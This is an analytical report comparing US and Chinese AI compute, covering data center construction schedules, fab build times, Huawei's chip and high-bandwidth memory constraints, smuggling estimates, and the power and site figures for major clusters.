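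The predicted slowdown has not shown up at the largest sites. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for compute at a single site had doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. Colossus 2's late November figure of 1.475 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's ranking is still on that trend. Power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

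Growth continued because companies started new data centers without waiting to learn what the last ones would earn. xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 eleven days after Colossus 1 reached 200,000 chips. By overlapping projects, a company can open a bigger data center every few months even if each takes two years. A lack of money has not stopped them yet. An Epoch case study of Anthropic in August concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, although Epoch had found in June that spending by the five largest cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations.

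Epoch AI's argument could still prove right later. Fairwater Wisconsin, one of the largest sites now under construction, should have about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in May 2028. That would be three times Colossus 2's current size, which implies a doubling time of about 11 months instead of seven. A Stargate site in New Mexico should be slightly larger, at 4.6 million, but Epoch doesn't expect it to be complete until the end of 2028. A builder as fast as xAI could start a bigger site in 2027 and finish it before then, so these forecasts probably miss some projects. They also cover single sites, while Epoch's argument was about a company's total compute.

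### Two schedules for a state starting now

Suppose a state decides in December 2026 to build an AI data center with one gigawatt of facility power and already has the chips, roughly 340,000 of the kind used at Abilene. It spends five months on land, permits and orders, about as long as Colossus 1 took from purchase to visible work. The first building would be running after 13 months and the full gigawatt after 21 at Colossus 2's pace, or after 21 and 34 months at Abilene's.

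Both versions assume that the state can get turbines and transformers in time. If it has to wait for a new grid connection, which takes four years on average in the United States, the buildings will be ready long before they have power. It would then do better to spread the chips among existing data centers with spare electricity, even though a single training run is simpler to manage at one site.

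A state without chips can order them on the first day. It needs the first batch only when the first building is nearly finished, and the rest in later batches, so starting without chips doesn't delay the project if a foreign supplier delivers on time. If no supplier will sell and the state has to build its own advanced fab, Epoch estimates that this step alone would take four to five years.

| Starting position in December 2026 | What sets the date | One gigawatt running |
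|---|---|---|
| Chips in hand, on-site power, Colossus 2's pace | Construction and turbines | September 2028 |
| Chips in hand, on-site power, Abilene's pace | Construction | October 2029 |
| Chips in hand, new grid connection | The grid | December 2030 |
| No chips, but a willing supplier | Same as above | Same as above |
| No chips and no supplier | The fab | 2031 or later |

In the last case the state should apply for permits and grid power immediately, because applications cost little and take a long time. It should wait to construct the buildings until the fab is close to working, because the buildings make up almost a third of the capital cost and would stand empty for years without chips.

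## Building chip factories and producing AI chips

A state that can't buy AI chips abroad has to make its own, which may take longer than the four to five years Epoch AI allows for an advanced fab. The state has to build the fab, install the tools, and then raise the yield, which is the share of chips that work. If foreign companies refuse to sell it the tools or the memory, it also has to learn to make those. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, needed about five years to get an American fab to high volume, even though it already knew the process and could buy the tools. Chinese chipmakers don't have all the process knowledge or access to all the tools they need.

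### What money can speed up

Construction is the step in producing chips that money can speed up most. Taiwanese contractors work on fabs around the clock, and a government elsewhere could pay for night shifts and waive permits. But the structure accounts for only $4 to 6 billion of the more than $20 billion that an advanced fab costs. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes these estimates to Exyte, an engineering firm that designs and builds fabs.

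Much of the rest of the money goes to tools. A typical fab has about 2,000 tools, each with around 50 connections to pipes and cables, so technicians must make about 100,000 connections. A rich owner can hire more technicians but still has to wait for machines that few companies make. The most advanced ones, which print circuits on silicon, come almost exclusively from the Dutch company ASML.

Yield is harder to raise by spending more money. Engineers raise it by running silicon wafers through the fab, finding the defects and adjusting the process, and each round takes months. They can run several experiments at once, but they need the results of one round to plan the next.

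Money helps least when a state has to invent chipmaking tools that foreign companies won't sell. It can pay for more engineers and prototypes, but a few foreign companies have the experience of making such machines work, so the state's engineers have to repeat much of the trial and error.

### How long fabs take to build

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or just over 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. The table lists the regional averages alongside Exyte's newer estimates, which also include time for permits and design.

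| Region | Construction to production, 1990–2020 (VerWey) | Permits and design before construction (Exyte) | Construction (Exyte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days | – | – |
| South Korea | 620 days | – | – |
| Taiwan | 654 days | 6 months | 13 months |
| Europe (VerWey includes the Middle East) | 690 days | 10 months | 24 months |
| China | 701 days | – | – |
| Americas (Exyte: United States) | 736 days | 14 months | 24 months |
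| Southeast Asia | 781 days | 7 months | 16 months |

Long-run averages don't show that American fabs have become slower to build while Chinese fabs have become faster. American fabs took an average of 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new ones fell from 55 to 22. Chinese fabs took 747 days in the 2000s and 675 in the 2010s, when China started 95 of them. American builders may have slowed down partly because they had less practice, though VerWey emphasizes permits more.

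These figures cover past construction, and they mix small fabs for older types of chips with large advanced ones. They also leave out expansions of existing sites, which companies such as TSMC and Samsung often build. Foreign companies owned most of the large advanced fabs in China, so the Chinese average reflects the speed of local builders and officials more than the skill of Chinese chipmakers.

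Exyte's totals, 19 months for Taiwan and 38 for the United States, can't be compared directly with VerWey's because they seem to end when the fab is finished, not when production starts. Still, a current project fits the Taiwanese figure. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reported in October that TSMC plans to start production at the fab in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later, though TSMC may have begun preparing before the news came out.

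### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC decided to build a fab in Arizona in 2020, at the urging of the American government. It held a ceremony in December 2022 for the arrival of the first tools (Patel, Lee and Koch 2025, *TSMC Overseas Fabs*). The fab was producing early chips by October 2024 and operating at high volume by December 2025, about four and five years after the decision. Some of the delay came from American permits, which take roughly twice as long as Taiwanese ones.

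The head of TSMC Arizona said in October 2024 that its yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues explain why this comparison makes the American fab look better than it is. TSMC had already made chips with the same process in Taiwan for more than two years, so engineers had worked out the settings before the process moved to Arizona. Most of the early Arizona chips were also only around 100 square millimeters, while the comparable Taiwanese fabs were making Nvidia processors of nearly 800, and smaller chips are less likely to contain a defect.

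TSMC quickly reached a good yield at its new Arizona site, which suggests that a company can move its know-how much faster than a newcomer could develop it. Its suppliers are harder to move. Most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers had not set up in Arizona by late 2025, and the fab bought its gases from an outside company, Linde, instead of using in-house systems as in Taiwan. An outage at Linde sent impure gas into the fab and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers. The fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million.

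TSMC's Arizona project has since recovered. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the first fab was contributing to profits, and that tools would start moving into the second in the fourth quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. The second fab should reach volume production in the second half of 2027, 6 to 15 months after its tools start arriving. The first fab took 22 months to go from its tool ceremony to early chips, so TSMC expects to be much faster this time. TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on December 4, 2026, as part of a $265 billion plan, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), but has given no production date for it.

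TSMC's Arizona site adds more to American latent power than its current output alone, because it already has trained staff, contractors and permits. But close to 90 percent of TSMC's employees are Taiwanese, and the site still depends on engineers and materials from Asia. If a war cut it off from Taiwan, it would probably be much less useful than an analyst would expect from its cleanrooms and tools.

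### Lithography and yield in China

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, sold under the name Ascend, and relies on SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, to produce them. SMIC's main handicap is lithography, the step in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Export controls keep the best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China, so SMIC uses older machines and prints a single layer in several passes. This lowers output, raises costs and creates more chances for error in each layer.

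According to Epoch AI's 2026 forecast of Huawei's production, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC's density to stay about twice SMIC's through 2030, because both manufacturers will improve and China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

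Huawei could make up for thin circuits with larger chips, but yield falls quickly as chips grow. If defects are spread evenly over a wafer,

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × chip area)

In an example from Epoch, if 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimeter phone processors work, the same density of defects would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter chips working. Huawei seems to have responded to this problem by using smaller pieces of silicon in its AI chips. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joined two pieces of about 665 square millimeters each, and this year's Ascend 950 joins two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch's example, the smaller size would raise the share of pieces that work from about 18 to 35 percent.

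SMIC's real yields are uncertain. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cited reports of yields below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC for the same class of chip. The smaller silicon also lowers performance. The Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and less than the 910C it replaces.

The 910C also relied on foreign components. A teardown found processors from TSMC, which Huawei had obtained through a shell company, and memory from South Korea. Judging Chinese chipmaking by Huawei's 800,000 Ascend chips of 2025 would therefore count a good deal of Taiwanese and Korean production as Chinese.

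### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in late 2024, before American export controls took effect, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share this year. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on Chinese memory makers, mainly CXMT.

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory, but HBM is new to it. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report from October that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, was usable. SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, gets around 70 percent. In tests, CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation. CXMT planned to start limited production by the end of December, almost exactly two years after the controls. In late November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet, according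 to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei sells chips with HBM under its own brand but doesn't name the manufacturer.

Prices show how bad the shortage is. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes an investigation by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker put the price of one unit of HBM3E at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Because the American rules classify a package mainly by its processor, smugglers attach Korean memory to worthless processors, and workshops in China then melt the solder and remove the memory. Huawei has reportedly told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Korean memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. The account relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, but Huawei would be unlikely to ask customers to find memory if it had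 enough domestic HBM.

### Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's

Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and sorts them by where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Korean HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
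| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM |

Together they come to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia should make 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's share is a little under 4 percent. The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks optimistic, given how late CXMT is starting. Without those chips the share would be about 3.3 percent, so an error there hardly matters this year, but it matters much more for later years, when the stockpile is gone.

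For those years Epoch calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. If memory is the bottleneck input, a company's output of compute is the amount of usable memory it gets times the compute it pairs with each gigabyte. The gap between the companies is therefore

Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's output = ratio of usable memory × ratio of compute per gigabyte

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte. Multiplying these ratios gives Nvidia nearly 200 times Huawei's output, so Huawei produces about half a percent as much. In 2028 the ratios are 11 and 9, so Huawei's output would be roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's, or about a million H100-equivalents against nearly a hundred million.

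China's memory supply improves very quickly in this forecast, but improvements in Nvidia's processors cancel most of the gain. Even if China had as much usable HBM as Nvidia in 2028, Huawei would produce only about a ninth as much compute. Huawei could pair more computing silicon with each gigabyte of HBM, but SMIC would then have to supply more wafers and might become the new bottleneck.

The 1 percent depends on several assumptions:

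- CXMT raises the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. These are the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimates.
- Its yields improve, and a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip.
- Huawei gets 65 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2028, because other Chinese chip designers want it too, and all of XMC's much smaller output.
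- Nvidia gets 44 percent of the world's HBM.
- Huawei has no foreign memory and makes no chips with slower memory.

Nvidia's chip designs are a large source of uncertainty. Epoch assumes that Nvidia's main chip of 2028 will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but early reports gave a figure of one terabyte. If Nvidia returned to one terabyte, the same memory supply would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, and Huawei's share would rise to about 4 percent.

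Foreign memory could change the result more. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, it would make 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch calls this implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. If the Shenzhen broker's $4,000 unit is a 24-gigabyte stack, the current street price is about $167 per gigabyte, and the memory would cost over $400 billion.

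McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, had reached a similar result using assumptions about numbers of chips instead of memory. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made four million chips in 2027, its output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent. He was arguing against selling better American chips to China, but his assumptions were generous to Huawei. His assumption that Huawei would make only Ascend 950s in 2027 is now out of date, because Huawei plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of that year, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei says the 960 will be twice as powerful as the 950. If all four million chips were 960s, the share would be about 4 percent.

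That launch is three quarters earlier than Huawei planned, but releasing a design earlier doesn't produce more memory. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted supply can't keep up.

### The case for Huawei

Huawei's defenders answer that the comparison should be between whole systems rather than single chips. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 processors, while Huawei already sells a system of 384 and is introducing one of up to 8,192. Huawei says in a press release (LiveNews.co.nz, *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era*, 2026) that its new architecture can make a million processors work as one computer and that the company is testing a cluster of 256,000.

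Large systems help make up for weak chips, but building them still takes enough chips. If the cluster uses Ascend 950s, it amounts to about 130,000 H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than xAI had at Colossus 1 in September 2024 and less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now. Chips at opposite ends of Huawei's largest systems also have to share connections, and Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how much this slows them down.

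A better objection is that the H100-equivalent measures arithmetic speed, while running a trained model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Epoch puts Huawei at 3.2 percent of Nvidia in 2028 when measured by memory bandwidth, compared with 1 percent in H100-equivalents. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham 2026) estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Huawei Ascends in running models and eight to ten in training them.

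Chinese developers can also manage with fewer chips than the comparison with Nvidia suggests. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators without going back to an earlier saved version. Cunningham finds the claim plausible, although the model is well below the frontier. The training run is an advance, because DeepSeek had earlier failed to complete one on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers. But the cluster may be less domestic than Meituan says. Cunningham thinks Meituan probably used chips of the Ascend 910B class, and TSMC made over two million processors for the 910B before it discovered who was buying them.

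Cunningham and Epoch mostly answer different questions. A million H100-equivalents a year would be enough for several large training runs, so China could probably train capable models on its own chips in 2028. China would still have far less compute than American companies for experiments and serving users.

Memory could also improve faster than Epoch expects. At a research conference in February 2027, Huawei will present an HBM design with data connections twice as dense as those in the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). The presentation gives little indication of when a factory could make the design in quantity. Epoch also tried a very optimistic case in which China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers in 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents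 in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Progress in lithography is slower. SMIC has kept improving its process with old machines, but the next version should increase density by only about 20 percent. Huawei mainly plans to avoid the problem by stacking two layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports a 54 percent gain in density on this year's phone processor. Stacking large AI chips is much harder, because both layers have to work. At the defect density in Epoch's example, about half of the stacked phone processors would work, but only around 1 percent of stacked chips measuring 800 square millimeters would. Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack denser circuits in 2028.

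### Whether export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Some critics say the controls push China to replace foreign technology sooner. Decent evidence supports this in chip design and software. DeepSeek is helping Huawei design future AI chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. It would have less reason to do so if it could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted. Chinese companies have also been buying equipment for stacking chips, most of which the controls don't cover. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of these machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

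China's effort began before the controls, however. It built 95 new fabs in the 2010s, and a 2017 government plan listed hardware among the country's weaknesses in AI. Beijing would have supported its chip industry even without the controls, though perhaps with less urgency.

The controls also withhold what the industry needs most, ASML's best machines. SMIC can't easily make dense chips without them, though Chinese engineers can still write software and design chips. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment began under the first Trump administration, so if Epoch is right about 2030, China will have gone about ten years without a replacement.

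So far the controls have probably reduced China's output of AI chips, even if they have increased its efforts to make them. Memory shows both effects. CXMT's HBM performs like an older generation and will probably cost more than foreign products, but CXMT can find buyers because they can't legally get enough of anything better. Producing it should help CXMT raise its yields, but meanwhile Huawei can't fill its orders. If Washington lifted the controls on memory, Huawei would probably make more chips immediately and CXMT would lose some of its best customers.

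## The United States and China measured layer by layer

Huawei can't make enough AI chips for its customers in China, so in September 2026 it shelved plans to sell them abroad (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). American companies have the chips but often struggle to power them. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) warns that most comparisons of the two countries implicitly assume that both are short of the same thing.

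The table compares the United States and China at each layer. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*; Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (2026); and Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese industry and technology.

| Layer | United States | China | Date and source | What the figures leave out |
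|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated | About 4.4 trillion kWh | 10.6 trillion kWh | 2025; Yew and Wen | Whether the power can reach data centers |
| Generating capacity added since 2020 | About 200 GW | Nearly 2,000 GW | November 2026; Freedom Frequency | Solar and wind plants run only part of the time |
| Share of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | October 2026; Epoch AI | Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad |
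| Largest known data center | 1,475,000 H100-equivalents | 123,000 H100-equivalents | October and November 2026; Epoch AI | Sites that nobody has found |
| Research talent | Better pay and more compute | More researchers | November 2026; Freedom Frequency | Headcounts, and how good the researchers are |
| Investment | Nearly $700 billion planned for 2026 | No comparable figure | April 2026; University of Washington | All but four American companies |
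| Revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic | Six leading firms earn about 10% as much | October 2026; Epoch AI | Google and other American companies |
| Best models | Six to nine months ahead | – | November 2026; Freedom Frequency | Unreleased models, and differences between tasks |

The lead in models is the least certain of these figures because it depends on which tests an analyst uses. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. Wang's estimate, made eighteen months later, implies that they still haven't. But RAND mainly argued that the United States would keep a large advantage in total compute even if the models converged, and that argument has held up.

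### How much of China's electricity AI can use

China generated about a third of the world's electricity in 2025. Its current five-year plan would add 1,500 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, more than the European Union's total capacity. Two thirds of the growth would come from renewable sources. China also has 39 nuclear power plants under construction, according to Wang, while the United States has none.

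AI needs very little of China's electricity. Horinger, a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, uses about 2.1 kilowatts for computing per H100-equivalent. By the highest central estimates, Chinese companies have nearly 3 million H100-equivalents, including those they rent abroad. Running all of them at Horinger's rate would take about 6 gigawatts, while China's power stations produce about 1,200 gigawatts on average. China could therefore multiply its AI compute several times over before national power generation became a problem.

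The United States faces a shortage of electricity for data centers. Yew and Wen cite the International Energy Agency's estimate that transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and report that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. The United States imports some of its transformers from China. Morgan Stanley analysts, quoted in The Daily Star, expected American data centers to be 44 gigawatts short of power between 2025 and 2028. OpenAI, which wants faster permits for its own projects, says an "electron gap" between the two countries threatens American leadership.

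But the two shortages start to matter at very different levels of compute. China lacks the chips to use power it already has, while American companies lack power for the huge number of chips they expect to buy. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 44 gigawatts could run roughly 40 million H100-equivalents, about twice what the whole world had at the end of 2025.

### China's share of the world's compute

Published estimates of China's share of AI compute range from 5 to 15 percent, mostly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. That count covered the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China had bought. It left out smuggled chips and any foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent.

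Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) then estimated that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world total. Nvidia had sold these chips to somebody, so they were already in the total and only move to China's column:

5% bought or made legally + 3% smuggled ≈ 8%

Epoch estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, which would put China's share at about 7 to 13 percent. Epoch added smuggled chips to its ownership data on April 30, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, so the 5 percent figure is out of date by Epoch's own method.

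The 10 percent estimate comes from customs records and Chinese production. It measures where chips have ended up since 2022, whoever owns them, and may include some smuggled chips. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Adding 3 percentage points for smuggling would therefore probably count some chips twice. The 10 percent location share is close to the 8 percent ownership share, so the difference needs little explanation.

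The highest estimate comes from older Epoch figures, which Tao (2025) cited in *China's AI compute centers*: about 70 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. China's share has probably fallen since then, because Epoch also found a decline in the share Chinese companies own, but part of the difference may come from the change of method.

Tao also gives an official Chinese total of 788 exaflops in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, and an H100 does about a thousandth of that at the precision the official figure uses.) The research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaflops by the end of that year, or just over a million H100-equivalents. Epoch's count of legally bought and Chinese-made chips comes to about 1.1 million. IDC's forecast and Epoch's count may not cover the same chips, but their closeness is reassuring.

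Rented compute raises the total again. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling and Western cloud services and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute Chinese AI services need and got 2.8 million. Its author had seen the first result and admits to a lot of guesswork, so the second estimate only weakly confirms the first.

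Rented chips are useful for training and serving models in peacetime, but a foreign government can order the supplier to switch them off. It makes sense to count all 2.7 million chips when measuring fielded capability today. In a crisis, China could rely only on the chips inside its borders, which numbered about 1.8 million at the end of 2025 by Epoch's two estimates, when OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million.

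### What the smuggling estimate rests on

Epoch estimated smuggling in two ways. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from legitimate supply chains or went missing. Epoch scales this figure up because authorities and journalists probably miss most smuggling. It assumes they detect about a quarter, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. The result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

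The other method multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the volume each one handles. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most of them moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This method gives about 700,000.

Both results are shaky because two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the alleged diversion. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, but in the indictment they explicitly describe only $510 million worth as reaching China. In the other, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported, but nobody has proved that the rest are in China.

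Other estimates are similar but not independent. ChinaTalk started from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security to reach its figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch used that study's method for its black-market estimate.

Even if smuggling were at the top of Epoch's range, the United States would still have more than five times as much compute as China. But smuggling may have supplied a third of China's compute.

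### Horinger, a data center with power to spare

If electricity could make up for a lack of chips, it should do so at Horinger, where power is plentiful and Huawei can supply its own chips. Yet Horinger has about 7 percent as much compute as Colossus 2, according to Cottier and Bye (2026) in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They used an earlier figure for Colossus 2 of 1.1 million H100-equivalents. On the late November figure of 1.475 million, the share is between 5 and 6 percent.

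Cottier and Bye used satellite images to rule out one of the campus's three zones because its buildings had too little cooling for AI chips. The other two zones had four complete buildings, with enough cooling for an estimated 286 megawatts of computing. Blurred fan blades and water vapor above a cooling tower suggested which buildings were running.

The chips couldn't be observed directly, so their number was inferred from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The uncertainty is large (36,000 to 141,000), but even the top of the range is less than a tenth of Colossus 2.

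The campus has room for more chips than it holds. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the computing power in use at 170 megawatts, well below the 286 that the buildings could support. One building had not opened, and Epoch assumes, based on a reported figure for the surrounding district, that about 24 percent of the rack space in the others is empty. Some empty space is normal in a new data center, so the gap is only modest evidence of a chip shortage.

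The expansion plans are better evidence. Epoch expects Horinger's electrical power for computing to more than double by early 2028, from 170 to 351 megawatts, but its compute to rise by only about three quarters, to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The next building will use Ascend 950 chips, which are slower at arithmetic than the 910C.

Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger used only about 11 percent of them. Even with all of them, the site would have less than half the compute of Colossus 2.

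Electricity helps at Horinger because it makes inefficient chips usable. The same compute would need about 68 megawatts with Nvidia's current chips, so Huawei uses roughly 100 extra megawatts to make up for its less efficient chips, and China can easily supply that power.

### Other Chinese clusters

Horinger is typical of large Chinese sites. The table compares five of them with two American sites, using the figures already given and others from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, *Alibaba Zhangbei* and *AI data centers updates*.

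| Site | Computing power (MW) | Compute (H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per MW | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 557 | Ascend 910C |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 476 | Ascend 910C |
| Huawei Wuhu | 197 | 53,000 | 269 | Ascend and Nvidia H20 |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | 118 | 48,000 | 407 | – |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 189 | Nvidia H20 |
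| All five Chinese sites | 875 | 337,000 | 385 | |
| OpenAI Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 | Nvidia B300 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 | Nvidia B200 and B300 |

Together, the Chinese sites have slightly more power than Abilene but a third of its compute, so ranking the two countries' data centers by megawatts would hide most of the American lead.

Zhangbei makes the point most clearly. It has almost exactly as much computing power as Horinger but only 40 percent of the compute, because Alibaba filled it with Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. (The H20 is better at running models than this figure suggests, since its memory is still fast.)

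Estimates for individual sites are rough. On November 6 Epoch cut its estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after changing its view of which chips were inside, though its estimate of the site's electrical power barely changed. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because the data include only systems that Epoch has verified.

China is expanding its sites, but they seem likely to keep providing less compute per megawatt than American ones. Once their current expansions are finished, Bayin Ulanqab, Wuhu and Horinger should together have about 1,500 megawatts, roughly what Epoch expects at Colossus 2 in early 2027, but they would have 37 percent as much compute as Colossus 2.

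DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, also plans a site of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab, part of which could open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for the site, and that the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. That is half the number Epoch estimates Huawei will make this year, and the chips would add about as much compute as Horinger has now. DeepSeek intends to use them to run models and has no current plans to train on them.

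### The case for China

The best argument for China's latent position is that it lacks only one input, AI chips, and could get them very quickly if a few governments changed their policies. McGuire calculated for the Council on Foreign Relations that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more compute than its own factories could produce until at least 2028. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million of them would also have more than doubled the compute inside China at the end of 2025. Running the chips would take a few gigawatts, well under 1 percent of what China generates.

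The controls could loosen. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes American policy as facing a choice between bargaining with China and enforcing the controls strictly, but calls a middle path more likely than either. If the controls did loosen, the United States would lose its main advantage much faster than it could build a power system the size of China's.

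China also has the industry to use AI once it has the compute. Wang credits China with more researchers, better coordination in spreading AI through the economy and a deliberate focus on manufacturing. He cites a Stanford survey in which 84 percent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Some Chinese researchers believe that combining AI with robots is a better route to general intelligence than making ever better models. Wang doesn't know whether they are right, but if they are, China's factories would be an advantage at the model layer too.

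Goujon and colleagues add that China has a protected home market and vast production capacity, and argue that the United States can match this scale only in a coalition with its allies. They also think China needs foreign markets to earn much from the layers above the models, so its advantage depends partly on other countries.

The argument from construction speed is weaker than the others. In China, Bayin Ulanqab took 15 months from land clearing to first operation, Zhangbei 16 and Horinger 20. In the United States, Abilene and New Carlisle each took 16. The Chinese builders may have been waiting for chips, in which case they could build faster with a ready supply, but there is no evidence from these sites that they would.

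### The case for the United States

Supporters of the American position answer that China lacks only computing power, which is the hardest input to get. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that "it all comes down to compute" and that the supply of the best chips depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. Washington could also tighten export controls if it took the race more seriously.

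Compute also helps the United States gain other resources. American AI developers earn far more than Chinese ones, which lets them hire researchers from around the world, including many from China. The researchers come partly for the pay and partly for access to more chips for their experiments. Their work improves the models, which bring in revenue to buy more chips. According to Epoch AI, investment in AI data centers and hardware reached 1.4 percent of American gross domestic product in early 2026, double its earlier share.

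Wang used to expect China to win in the long run. He calls it an "engineering state" and the United States a "lawyerly society", and he reasoned that China would have almost every other advantage if it could solve its chip problem. He has changed his mind over the past year, mostly because the compute gap is still widening. American laboratories get the newest chips, while Chinese ones have to rent or smuggle them. He now thinks Chinese chips will take at least another decade to approach the best American ones.

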